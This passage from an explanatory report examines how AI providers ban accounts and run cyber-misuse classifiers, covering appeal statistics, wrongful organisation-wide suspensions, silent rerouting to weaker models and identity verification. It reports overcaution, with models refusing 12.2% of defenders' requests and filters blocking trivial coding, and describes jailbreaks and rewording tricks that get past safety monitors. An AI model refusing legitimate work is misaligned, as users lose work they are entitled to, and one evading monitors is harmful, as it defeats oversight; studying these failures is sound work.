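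A Chinese commentary by ASI 启示录 (2026), *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*, notes that Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown of the reasons for its bans, and features extreme content prominently among the likely reasons. Anthropic's child-safety figures don't support that emphasis. The company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse material, in the first half of 2026. Even if each report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up only about one in 750 of the total.

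Growth and resale are more plausible causes. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 1,206% higher than a year earlier. The company estimated in its IPO prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* mentions two such violations, unauthorised resale of access and use from unsupported countries such as Russia. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) describes a market of middlemen who keep looking to replace blocked accounts. A middleman who loses one account a week adds 26 bans to a half-year's total, so the number of bans can grow much faster than the number of people behind them.

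Resale would not explain why more appeals succeed, since resellers have a weak case. Perhaps the monitors made more mistakes, or the reviewers became more lenient. A single faulty filter could also have caused thousands of bans that Anthropic later lifted together. In January 2026, during the same half-year, Anthropic tightened its defences against outside programs posing as Claude Code. VentureBeat reports that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, acknowledged that abuse filters had banned some users by mistake. He gave no number that would show how much of the rise this explains.

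### How many of the bans were wrong

If every overturn corrects an error, and wrongly banned users always appeal and always win, then 42,000 of the bans in early 2026 were wrong, or 0.37% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number is about 1.2 million. Anthropic's data are compatible with both estimates.

The difference comes from who appeals. Suppose reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The appeals of early 2026 then included 42,000 wrong bans and 356,000 right ones, so the odds that an appealed ban was wrong were 0.118 to 1. If wrongly banned users are r times as likely to appeal as rightly banned ones, these odds are r times the odds among all bans, which are therefore 0.118 / r.

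| How often wrongly banned users appeal | Share of all bans that are wrong | Number in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.37% | 42,000 |
| Ten times as often as rightly banned users | 1.2% | about 133,000 |
| Equally often | 10.6% | about 1.2 million |
| Half as often | 19% | about 2.2 million |

Users who did nothing wrong probably appeal more readily than resellers, who can open another account. That favours the upper half of the table. But many harmless users also have little to lose from a ban. Someone who tried the free version twice may never notice it, while a rule-breaker with a $200 subscription has good reason to appeal.

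The assumption about reviewers is also doubtful. Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* describes a man who, by his own account, used Claude from Russia through a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Anthropic banned him right after he proved his identity with a Russian passport, and restored his account about three hours after he appealed. If the story is true, the company lifted a ban that its region rule would have justified. Overturns like this one are counted as corrected errors. Reviewers can also uphold a wrongful ban, and the totals would not show it.

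Users who appealed in late June may not have received an answer until July, so when appeals are growing fast, dividing one half-year's overturns by its appeals can understate the share that eventually succeed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts by the date of the appeal or of the decision, or whether three attempts by one person count as three appeals.

A random audit would avoid most of this. Anthropic would draw, say, 1,000 bans from the whole half-year, whether or not anyone had appealed, and give them to reviewers who had not handled them. To make the review blind, it would remove the original verdicts and mix in accounts that the monitor had scored just below its threshold. Otherwise the reviewers would know that every file belonged to a banned user, and might look for reasons to agree. Two people would judge each case separately, and a third would settle disagreements.

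If the reviewers found 10 wrongful bans among the 1,000, the estimated error would be 1%. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percentage points. Applied to 11.4 million bans, that means roughly 114,000 wrongful ones, with a range from about 45,000 to 185,000. This is still wide, but far narrower than the range in the table above. At ten minutes per judgement, two reviewers per case would need about 330 hours in all. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

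If 95% of the bans hit accounts that resellers had registered in bulk, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 other users, and wrongful bans among them would barely affect the overall error rate. It would be better for Anthropic to sample each ground for a ban and each type of customer separately, and to have security specialists judge the bans for suspected cyber abuse. An audit reviewer who sees only the same account records as the monitor also can't know that a strange burst of requests came from a university course, so Anthropic would have to ask the user in some cases.

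Even a perfect audit of bans would measure only their precision, not the false-positive rate.

### The appeal as the user experiences it

Users first learn of a ban by email. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reproduces a notice that Anthropic sent in April 2026 to Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated the Usage Policy, and that its team had then reviewed the signals. Anthropic did not say what the signals were or which rule they violated, although European law requires many online services to give reasons for such decisions.

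To appeal, the user logs in at claude.ai with the banned account, since Anthropic shows the form only to logged-in users. The same screen offers the data export described earlier and an option to delete the account. If the hold applies to an organisation, a member clicks "Request a review" next to its name. To contest a warning, users have to send an email.

On its help page, Anthropic attributes slow replies to a recent launch and a rise in email, and gives no deadline. Users' reports vary widely. In *Меня заблокировали в Claude*, a writer for AppleInsider.ru says Anthropic paused his account on the night of 1 October 2026 for "unusual activity". He was promised an answer within ten days and got a final refusal, without a reason, in under three. He says he always connected from the same Finnish IP address and paid with his own Uzbek card, both from supported countries. But an IP address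 shows only where a connection appears to come from, and if he was in Russia, the ban was correct under the region rule.

The developer hugodaniel writes in *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* that he believes he lost his account over a file of instructions for Claude Code. He filled in the appeal form and then wrote to customer support, but says the only message he ever received was a credit note refunding his money. ASI 启示录 retells a complaint in which Anthropic called its second refusal final, after which the appeal screen showed a fixed message instead of a form. These people wrote because something had gone badly for them, so their cases can't show how long a typical appeal takes.

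A successful appeal doesn't necessarily restore everything. The man in the Mosregtoday story got his account back, but on the free plan. Anthropic refunded $78.97 for the unused part of his subscription, and he then paid $100 to subscribe again. In the statistics, his case would count as one overturn, the same as a case in which a user regains everything within minutes.

Waves of bans also affect how many appeals arrive at once. Inc. Russia reports that from 1 October 2026, users in Russia, Hong Kong and mainland China found their accounts disabled, some after more than a year on the same foreign address. Anthropic made no public comment on that wave. When thousands of people appeal in the same week, most of them from countries where the ban is justified under the rules, a harmless user whose employer routes traffic through a foreign server has to wait behind them all. That user's appeal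 also looks much like the others.

### When a whole organisation loses access

Belo's case is the better documented of two organisation-wide suspensions in April 2026. Its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X on 17 April that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 accounts. Staff lost their conversation histories and the connections they had built between Claude and other software. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Molina announced the accounts were back more than 15 hours after his first post. He attached an email from Anthropic, which apologised and said it had investigated the appeal.

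The term "false positive" is Molina's, and he qualified it with "apparently". Still, the apology and full restoration make it unlikely that the ban was justified. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) lists the event as a mistaken suspension, but an AI system wrote the description, so the entry does not independently confirm the mistake. Bruno Ferreira points out in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) that outsiders cannot tell whether the firm regained access because of its appeal or because of the bad publicity. If publicity was the reason, firms without a large audience can expect to wait longer.

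According to Anthropic's original notice, its team had reviewed the signals before the ban, so a second check took place and failed. If the reviewers saw only the signals that had set off the alarm, they had little chance of recognising a false alarm. The appeal added evidence that Belo was a real company with real staff, which a reviewer could presumably have looked up before the ban.

The only evidence for the other suspension is a user's forum post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* by alpinisme. It describes an agricultural technology company where about 70 people woke up on a Monday to emails saying their Claude accounts had been suspended. Each email read as if it concerned one person, so alpinisme first searched his own recent activity for a cause. Colleagues realised that everyone had lost access only when they compared notes on Slack. Even the administrators were locked out,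 and they had received no warning. A day and a half after submitting the form, the company had no answer. Messages through other channels, including one to an Anthropic employee who had commented on Belo's case, had also gone unanswered.

The company paid separately for API access, which lets its own software send requests to Claude. According to alpinisme, that access kept working and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it, but the administrators could no longer see usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses. If Anthropic thought the company was dangerous, leaving the API open made little sense. Alpinisme wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had triggered the ban. A Reddit version of the story, which gentic.news (2026) summarises in an AI-generated article, gives about 110 users instead of 70. Neither version includes a reply from Anthropic,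 so it is unclear whether the ban was a false positive.

A commenter at Tom's Hardware suggested that an employee might really have asked for something criminal, perhaps for a novel or as a joke, and this possibility applies to both firms. In that case, the flag on one person could be right while the suspension of the other 59 or 69 was still wrongful. Alpinisme makes the same objection from the customer's side, since a disgruntled employee or a careless intern could get the entire business cut off.

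Collective suspension multiplies even a small risk. Suppose each employee has a chance of one in 1,000 per year of triggering a false alarm, and that any such alarm closes the organisation. A firm with 70 users then has a chance of

1 − 0.999⁷⁰ ≈ 6.8%

of losing everything within a year. Each employee's own risk of lost access rises from 0.1% to 6.8%, almost all of it because of colleagues. The figures are invented, but the effect holds for any small risk, and it grows with the size of the firm.

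A provider may have reason to ban a whole organisation. If the "organisation" is a reseller's shell with 70 customers, closing one seat would only move its traffic to the other 69, so Anthropic would need to stop all of them together. Anthropic therefore has to find out whether the organisation itself is the offender, and an established firm with a public website and a payment history is easier to check than an anonymous individual. Where the evidence points to one member, the provider could suspend that member and tell the administrators, who can investigate internally. Defender can similarly contain a single user or device and leave the rest of the network running.

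### The ban for running an evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is a program that gives language models large sets of test questions and scores their answers, which lets researchers compare models from different companies. Daily News' *Discussion Sparked Over Alleged Anthropic Account Ban for Using Evaluation Harness* summarises a Twitter complaint that Anthropic had banned a developer for using its harness with another company's model. The person who drew attention to the case was responding to someone else's complaint and had no inside knowledge, so the claimed reason for the ban was second-hand.

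According to Daily News' *Anthropic Clarifies API Ban Policy Regarding LLM Evaluation Harnesses*, an Anthropic representative replied that the company doesn't ban people for running such tests with other models and attributed the ban to a false positive by an automated account classifier. The company also offered the developer a job opportunity. Both articles are machine-written summaries of social media posts, so they are weak evidence for the exact wording. If the summary is right, though, the company itself named the type of monitor that failed, which is rarer evidence than a lifted ban.

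Daily News doesn't report which pattern misled the classifier, but it may have mistaken testing a model for copying it. Developers can copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a large number of scripted questions. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of collecting more than 23 million exchanges through 5,400 fake accounts between May and July 2026, according to Inc. Russia. That averages about 4,300 exchanges per account, and a developer who runs a few large benchmarks can easily send as many. To distinguish testing from copying, a classifier would need evidence besides volume, such as whether the questions come from published test sets or whether hundreds of accounts are dividing the work between them.

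### Google's suspensions of Antigravity users

Google's case arose from the flat monthly fee for Antigravity, its programming environment, in which AI agents write and run code with the company's Gemini models. Subscribers pay up to $250 a month. When they log in, Google issues an OAuth token, which lets a program act for the account without the password. Some subscribers gave this token to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, which could then use Gemini on the flat fee through servers meant for Antigravity.

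Over the weekend before 23 February 2026, Google cut off many Antigravity users. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other customers, according to VentureBeat. He acknowledged that some of the users had not known they were breaking the terms and promised them a way to regain access. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports his explanation that Google had blocked accounts where most activity came from outside the Antigravity product, and that in many cases over 90% of the traffic came through a proxy. The purpose was to protect capacity, so "malicious" here meant something closer to use that broke the terms and was expensive to serve.

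Google said it had cut access only to Antigravity, but some users reported losing Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for the same models, or their whole Google account. One user published an email notifying him that Google had disabled his account for a policy violation. The email did not mention OpenClaw, and the account may have been disabled for another reason. People who lose a whole Google account can also lose their mail and photographs, which would be a much harsher penalty for the same offence than losing Antigravity alone.

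Many of the affected users posted on Google's developer forum, and some admit the breach. In *Appeal*, a user apologises for connecting an outside tool through OAuth, says he didn't know about the rule, and says he never received the appeal form Google had mentioned elsewhere. Another, in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, had been running OpenClaw with a different company's model when, by his account, it fell back on Antigravity because of a setting left over from an old test. Google's monitor correctly flagged both users, though the second says he hadn't meant to use Antigravity at all.

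Several cases depend on what counts as a third-party tool. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, the user vrbarros first denied using any outside tools, extensions or automation, and suspected that his many parallel chats had looked like bot activity. When asked for details, he mentioned a browser extension that displayed his quota usage. A Google employee replied that the extension had contacted the company's servers in the background and that the systems had therefore "accurately flagged" him. In *My account has been suspended, and I don’t understand why*, a user who says he never installed OpenClaw had also connected a quota display, and had logged into four family accounts.

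Google considered these uses breaches of its terms, so by its reading the suspensions were not false positives. But people who check their quota are hardly the ones who overloaded the service. If the monitor measured the share of requests that came from outside the product, as Mohan's figure of 90% suggests, a small quota-checking extension could easily have reached that share. Vrbarros had used Antigravity for only a few hours. If he had typed 20 requests in four hours while an extension checked his quota once a minute, 240 of the 260 requests, or 92%, would have come from the extension. Google hasn't disclosed how it counted requests, and a minimum volume would have spared light users like him.

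The remaining users deny any breach. asd_qi, in *Appeal Regarding False Positive ToS Flag on Developer Account*, blamed a local proxy that kept changing his internet address. A user in *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* suspected an outdated version of Antigravity on an old Mac. Mauricio_Thales, in *I got banned in AntiGravity*, admitted to using OpenCode, another coding agent, but said he had never linked it to his Google account. A Google employee answered by quoting the terms. Any of these users may be telling the truth, but vrbarros also sincerely denied using third-party tools until someone asked the right question. Google, unlike the users, held the connection records that could have settled each case.

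### Lifting every suspension at once

On 27 February, four days after Mohan's statement was reported, the Antigravity team announced that it was welcoming back everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. Mohan had spoken only of users who qualified. Google kept the rule against these tools and, according to PiunikaWeb, stated in its published answers that Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode are forbidden with an Antigravity login. Anyone who wants to use such tools with Gemini should get an API key, which Google bills by use.

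On the forum, Google's staff called the measure "a system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". They posted nearly the same message in reply to different stories. In the thread that asd_qi started about his changing internet address, a second user had admitted to having OpenClaw installed and had since removed it. The staff replied only about bans linked to third-party tools and did not say whether asd_qi's explanation was correct.

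A bulk reversal helps users who never found the form or could not prove what their software had done, and it doesn't favour those with a large following. It is also faster than individual review. If Google had suspended 10,000 accounts (an invented number), reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken almost 1,700 hours, and the last user might have waited weeks for a decision. The harm from letting rule-breakers back in was small by comparison, because Google could suspend them again if they carried on.

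Google did not publish which of its flags had been wrong, and may not have found out. It lifted the suspensions of both the person who had run OpenClaw around the clock and the person with an unstable internet connection. Lifting every suspension would also make the overturn rate useless as a measure of the monitor's accuracy, since the rate would be near 100% however accurate the monitor was. Bulk corrections could have had a smaller effect of the same kind on Anthropic's figures for early 2026, where a few would be enough to raise the rate from 3% to 10%.

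Restoring an account also doesn't fix the detector. In the thread where some users celebrated getting their accounts back, others reported new suspensions within days and asked whether the amnesty would include them. Most of those users had used a third-party tool, so the monitor was probably working as Google intended. But a user flagged for something harmless, such as asd_qi if his proxy was the cause, could just as easily have been flagged again, because Google had never told him what to change.

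Later appeals offered little room to explain such a cause. In *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, a paying subscriber complained that the form had only a checkbox and no field for context, so he sent his account through the feedback window in Antigravity and also posted it on the forum. Such a form suits a user who admits the breach and promises to stop, but it gives the reviewer nothing to check when the user denies the breach.

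Google could have measured how many of its suspensions were wrong without making any user wait for the result. Before lifting all the suspensions, it could have drawn 500 suspended accounts at random and kept their connection records for reviewers to examine afterwards. If the reviewers found that 50 of the 500 had been wrongly suspended, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a margin of about 2.6 points. They would also know which harmless patterns the monitor had misclassified as OpenClaw.

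## Cyber-misuse classifiers that block or downgrade users at OpenAI and Anthropic

A provider can also leave a suspected user's account open and restrict only what the model does for that user. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026 for its coding agent, Codex. When a classifier flagged a request as a possible step in a cyberattack, OpenAI rerouted it to an older model. Rerouting is milder than a ban, but users can go for hours without noticing it because they still get answers.

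OpenAI added the classifiers as a precaution, because GPT-5.3-Codex might have "High" cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But it was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests (hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications and complete operations in a simulated network).

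On some tests, the new model did little or no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It succeeded in 90% of attempts on the web applications, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the two scored the same on the puzzles. These scores are relevant to the case for rerouting because rerouting prevents only the extra harm that the stronger model could do. They are a rough guide, though, since flagged requests went to GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5.2-Codex.

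### How OpenAI's monitor sorts requests

The monitor first uses a fast topic classifier to decide whether text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies it using OpenAI's list of threats. The list separates harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or data from someone else's system, from *dual-use* work, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. It also divides dual-use work into low-risk and high-risk. Complex exploits, automated searches for vulnerabilities and large-scale scanning count as high-risk even when nobody steals or destroys anything.

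The reasoning monitor flags both harmful actions and high-risk dual-use work. A company may pay a penetration tester to break into its own systems, and that work can trigger a flag that is correct by OpenAI's labels but a false positive in the sense used here. Security analysts complain about these benign triggers. Even a perfect classifier would produce them, because the category includes legitimate work.

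OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand. Some were jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Others were on the border between low-risk and high-risk dual use. For users' prompts, the monitor detected 77.8% of the cases it should flag, with a precision of 37.1%. For the model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three out of four flagged responses were false positives. OpenAI acknowledged that it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous use.

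OpenAI doesn't say what share of the test responses deserved a flag, but a detection rate of 88.8% and a precision of 24.1% mean it was at most about 26%. At that share, the monitor would have flagged every other response as well. If the share was 10%, the monitor wrongly flagged about 31% of the rest. Ordinary requests are easier to classify, so the false-positive rate in daily use should be far lower, which would raise precision. But dangerous requests are also rarer in daily use, which lowers precision, and OpenAI's test can't show which effect is larger.

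The two-part design protects people who defend computer systems much less than it protects other users, because their requests really are about cybersecurity and so always reach the reasoning monitor. Suppose, using invented rates, that the topic classifier wrongly passes on 2% of ordinary code and the reasoning monitor wrongly flags 5% of the harmless text it reads. A web designer's request then has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, because both parts have to make a mistake. A security engineer's harmless request has a 5% chance, because only the monitor has to make one.

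### From flagged requests to restricted accounts

OpenAI also counts flags over time as strikes against an account, and a person reviews the sessions in certain high-risk cases. Depending on the findings, the company may warn the user, restrict access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a personal blog post (Vaughan, 2026), repeated flags could lead Codex to reroute every request from an account to a weaker model, even a request to change the colour of a button, until the user verified their identity or the restriction lapsed.

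Restricting accounts based on the number of flags penalises heavy users. The table assumes that an account is restricted after three flags in a month and that false flags occur independently at the rates in the previous example.

| Harmless user | Requests a month | False-positive rate | Expected false flags | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional developer | 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.1% |
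| Full-time developer | 4,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 76% |
| Security engineer | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | almost 100% |

If Codex checked each request separately, the full-time developer would get four weaker answers in a month instead of losing the better model altogether. In practice, flags also cluster, because a project that triggers the classifier once is likely to trigger it again, so they affect fewer people but affect them repeatedly.

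In *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex users, OpenAI announced that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases" because the verification programme, at the time the way for restricted accounts to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex, might not suit everyone. The change could make some attacks harder to detect. OpenAI's own analysis of the threat concluded that serious attacks are campaigns, best judged as a whole rather than by single actions. An attacker who splits a break-in into fifty innocent-looking questions may pass each check, whereas a record of the whole account could expose the pattern.

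### The rerouting complaints of February 2026

A week after the launch, a Codex user on a Pro plan noticed that the model had become much slower over an afternoon and that its answers felt different. The user turned on Codex's logs and posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on the discussion site Hacker News. A log entry from 20:41 UTC on 12 February listed the model for a completed response as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The user later wrote that the rerouting had returned even after identity verification.

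Nobody has verified this account, and the log entry shows which model answered but not why. Slow responses alone are weak evidence, since a busy service is also slow. But the substitution matches what OpenAI describes on its help page, and others reported the same experience. A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that the company was taking the model away from people with "false triggers about cybersecurity". Some users blamed a bug that they believed OpenAI had already fixed, though users can't tell from outside whether a bug or an overcautious threshold caused the flagging.

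The forum participant also passed on an answer that appears to come from OpenAI. It said affected users had to verify their identity to regain GPT-5.3-Codex, and promised that every version of Codex would notify users when they were being rerouted. The promise implies that many of them hadn't been told. OpenAI's help page confirms that at one point only an early test version of the command-line tool showed the notice, with the other versions due to follow within days.

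OpenAI wrote on its help page that it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but did not give the number of affected users. Even if that expectation was accurate, a share of traffic is a poor measure of harm when whole accounts are rerouted. If Codex had downgraded 0.5% of accounts with average use, 0.5% of traffic would have been affected, but those users would have lost the better model for all their work.

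The missing notices also distorted OpenAI's picture of its own errors. OpenAI asks users to report false positives with Codex's `/feedback` command, but users who got no notice and thought the service was just slow would not have known there was anything to report. Complaints would therefore have been lowest when the notices were missing.

Anthropic made a similar mistake later in the year, over requests about developing large language models rather than about hacking. It had secretly restricted how its model Fable 5 handled such requests, and it apologised in June, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison reproduces, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic nevertheless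 decided to make the restrictions visible, which lets users object to an error or choose another tool. Flagged requests would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic warned Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Why defensive work looks like an attack

To fix a vulnerability, a defender first has to find it and often has to show that it can be exploited, which are the same steps an attacker takes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to repair the code or someone planning to break in. The word "my" is the only sign that the user owns the code, and anyone can type it. The classifier also can't see a contract that permits a penetration test, because the contract is stored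 elsewhere.

Vaughan collected complaints from Codex's public page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users said they had been flagged for working on code that handles logins, working on software that reads network protocols, and debugging a program in a sealed-off environment. One user reported a flag during routine changes to a user interface, another while preparing a machine-learning entry for a competition. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), a post from August, still gives examples of this kind, including checking a known vulnerability in a software component. All of these complaints are unverified, and Vaughan's explanations for the individual flags are guesses.

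He advises stating a defensive purpose, for instance by replacing "Find vulnerabilities in the auth module" with a request to review the module's weaknesses before release. He also suggests adding a project file that says the code has no offensive purpose. This may well reduce false flags, but attackers can write the same sentences. If the classifier gave them much weight, it would flag users who had read the advice less often, whatever their intent.

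Detectors of *prompt injection* (hiding instructions for an AI system in text it reads) can make a closely related error called *over-defence*, which means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack. *InjecGuard* (2024) scores over-defence separately from accuracy on attacks and on ordinary harmless text. The separate score is necessary because ordinary text seldom contains suspicious words. A detector that reacts to "ignore" might do well on ordinary text but still flag a teacher's question about which instructions a pupil ignored. The paper's test set, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts with words that are typical of attacks.

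The InjecGuard paper traces part of the problem to training data. The researchers combined 20 public datasets and found few examples of some formats common in attacks, such as tables in CSV files. They added examples to fill the gaps, including 435 generated for the purpose, and ended up with 61,089 harmless samples and 15,666 injections. Detectors have changed since 2024, so the paper is better evidence of what kind of error occurs than of how common it is now.

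*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Language models refused 291 of the requests (12.2%), although all came from defenders. The refusal rate was 19.5% for a model with a strong emphasis on safety, 10.2% for a leading general model and 6.6% for an open-source one. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

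Vocabulary explains less of the problem than those two rates suggest. If the rates cover all the conversations, only about 5% of the requests contained alarming words, and those requests account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Removing the words would therefore have left most of the errors in place. The study measured refusals by the models themselves, which are a different safeguard from the separate classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic run alongside their models.

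The most severe complaint about classifiers reacting to vocabulary comes from a recruiter for security firms. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe describes pasting applicants' résumés into ChatGPT, some of which listed "penetration testing" and "exploit development" as past work. According to the post, OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with a standard message. A staff member then moved the matter to a private support ticket, so the outcome is unknown and the story unverified. If the story is true, the classifier misclassified text about hacking as a request to hack.

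### Feedback, verification and safety identifiers

OpenAI offers three remedies, which correct different things. A report through `/feedback` helps OpenAI tune the classifier but doesn't give the user the better model back. Vaughan quotes a typical GitHub reply in which OpenAI's staff thanked a user and promised to use the report for tuning. Like appeals, these reports are a biased sample of the classifier's errors.

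Users can regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on the day it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals verified their identity on a web page, firms could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply for an invitation. Users who often did high-risk dual-use work had to join to keep the advanced capabilities, though OpenAI said it aimed for very few people to need to. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests from vetted defenders and could help them analyse programs without the source code.

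The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. Its requirements have grown, and by late 2026 OpenAI required individual members to have a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key that meets a current technical standard. A passkey stored on a phone isn't enough. The programme excludes minors and is unavailable in some regions. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red reduces them on Astra, OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI may still block or reroute approved users when a request appears high-risk or too ambiguous.

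OpenAI's *safety identifiers* are codes for individual end users, like those Anthropic recommends to firms that build on its models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, a firm without these codes can temporarily lose access for all its users. If the firm uses them, OpenAI can block only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Requests then return a `cyber_policy` error. A restriction lasts seven days, and anyone who needs access back sooner has to contact support.

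As with bans on whole companies, each user's small risk adds up. If 5,000 customers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per week of wrongly exceeding the threshold, a firm without identifiers has a 39% chance each week of losing the model for everyone. Identifiers depend on the firm's honesty, because a firm that wanted to protect an attacker could give the attacker a new one every day. OpenAI therefore still has reason to monitor the whole organisation.

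These rules apply to OpenAI's most capable cyber models, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it rates as High, and GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates as Critical, the level above. For organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer. So the shift towards request-level checks hasn't replaced account-level restrictions in this part of the service.

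### Should harmless users have to prove who they are?

Users whom OpenAI's classifier misjudges must correct the error themselves through verification. They have to show an identity document, perhaps buy a security key, and wait. People without a suitable document or in an unsupported region can't correct the error at all. If verification fails, support staff can neither override the decision nor explain the checks behind it.

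OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue members because of a technical fault in its verification system. It apologised and asked them to reapply under the current requirements, which meant proving their identity again, with no guarantee of approval.

OpenAI argues in its defence that a request doesn't reveal intent. If a tester and a thief send the same sentence, even a better classifier can't tell them apart, so the provider needs other evidence, such as verified identity. In the session example from the first section, a flag meant an 8.7% chance of harm. If attackers were a tenth as likely as harmless users to have verified their identity, that chance would fall to about 0.9% for a flagged user who had verified.

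By the same arithmetic, failing to verify is almost no evidence of bad intent. If only 5% of harmless users had verified, the chance that an unverified user who is flagged has bad intent would rise from 8.7% to just 9%. OpenAI therefore can't cite a failure to verify as a reason to treat the remaining users more harshly than before.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that intent should not be the main question. They propose rating the technical content of a request on five points: how much it contributes to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how complex the task is, how much the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Providers could then allow common requests with high defensive value for everybody, which would spare many people from verification, including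 most of those on Vaughan's list. But a working exploit against hospital software contains the same dangerous content whether an attacker or a defender requests it, so the provider still needs to know who is asking.

Requiring verification is therefore reasonable for people who regularly need dangerous capabilities. But a developer whose interface code was misclassified, or a recruiter flagged while processing résumés, does not need permission to write exploits. A more accurate classifier and a quick way to correct its mistakes would help them more than verification.

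The benefits of strict flagging are also less certain than its drawbacks, because a skilled attacker may get past a classifier that regularly stops honest developers. Before the launch, OpenAI paid testers to attack the reasoning monitor. In one campaign, they submitted 279 reports of harmful content that the monitor had allegedly missed, and experts confirmed 132 of them. The British government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that, with repeated attempts, worked across a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI points out that the monitor is only one of several safeguards.

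### Claude Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic introduced comparable safeguards with Claude Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) dates the release to 16 April and reports that Anthropic was holding back the more capable Mythos because of safety concerns. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the safeguards automatically detected and blocked requests that suggested prohibited or high-risk cyber activity. Blocked users received no answer, not even from a weaker model.

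Complaints soon appeared on the forum of Cursor, a code editor that lets people use models from several companies. *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy* described an error after every action in a user's internal software project, which Opus 4.6 had handled for weeks without trouble. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), another user listed failed requests, including changing a setting from true to false and writing "Hello, world!". The error supposedly became more frequent when the user repeated a prompt.

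These individual complaints are unverified. The error messages cited the Usage Policy in general, so a classifier for some other kind of harm may have caused the blocks. The trigger may also have been something other than the typed request, because a coding tool usually sends the model parts of the project and the earlier conversation too. For example, "Hello, world!" could be blocked because the tool also sent a file full of security tests.

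A reply in the thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* is better evidence that the problem was widespread. The writer, apparently a member of Cursor's staff, called the new model's filters "noticeably stricter" than those of Opus 4.6 and said Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. Cursor handles requests from many customers and can compare the two models, though it had an interest in showing that it was not at fault. The writer gave no error rate and advised switching to a different model.

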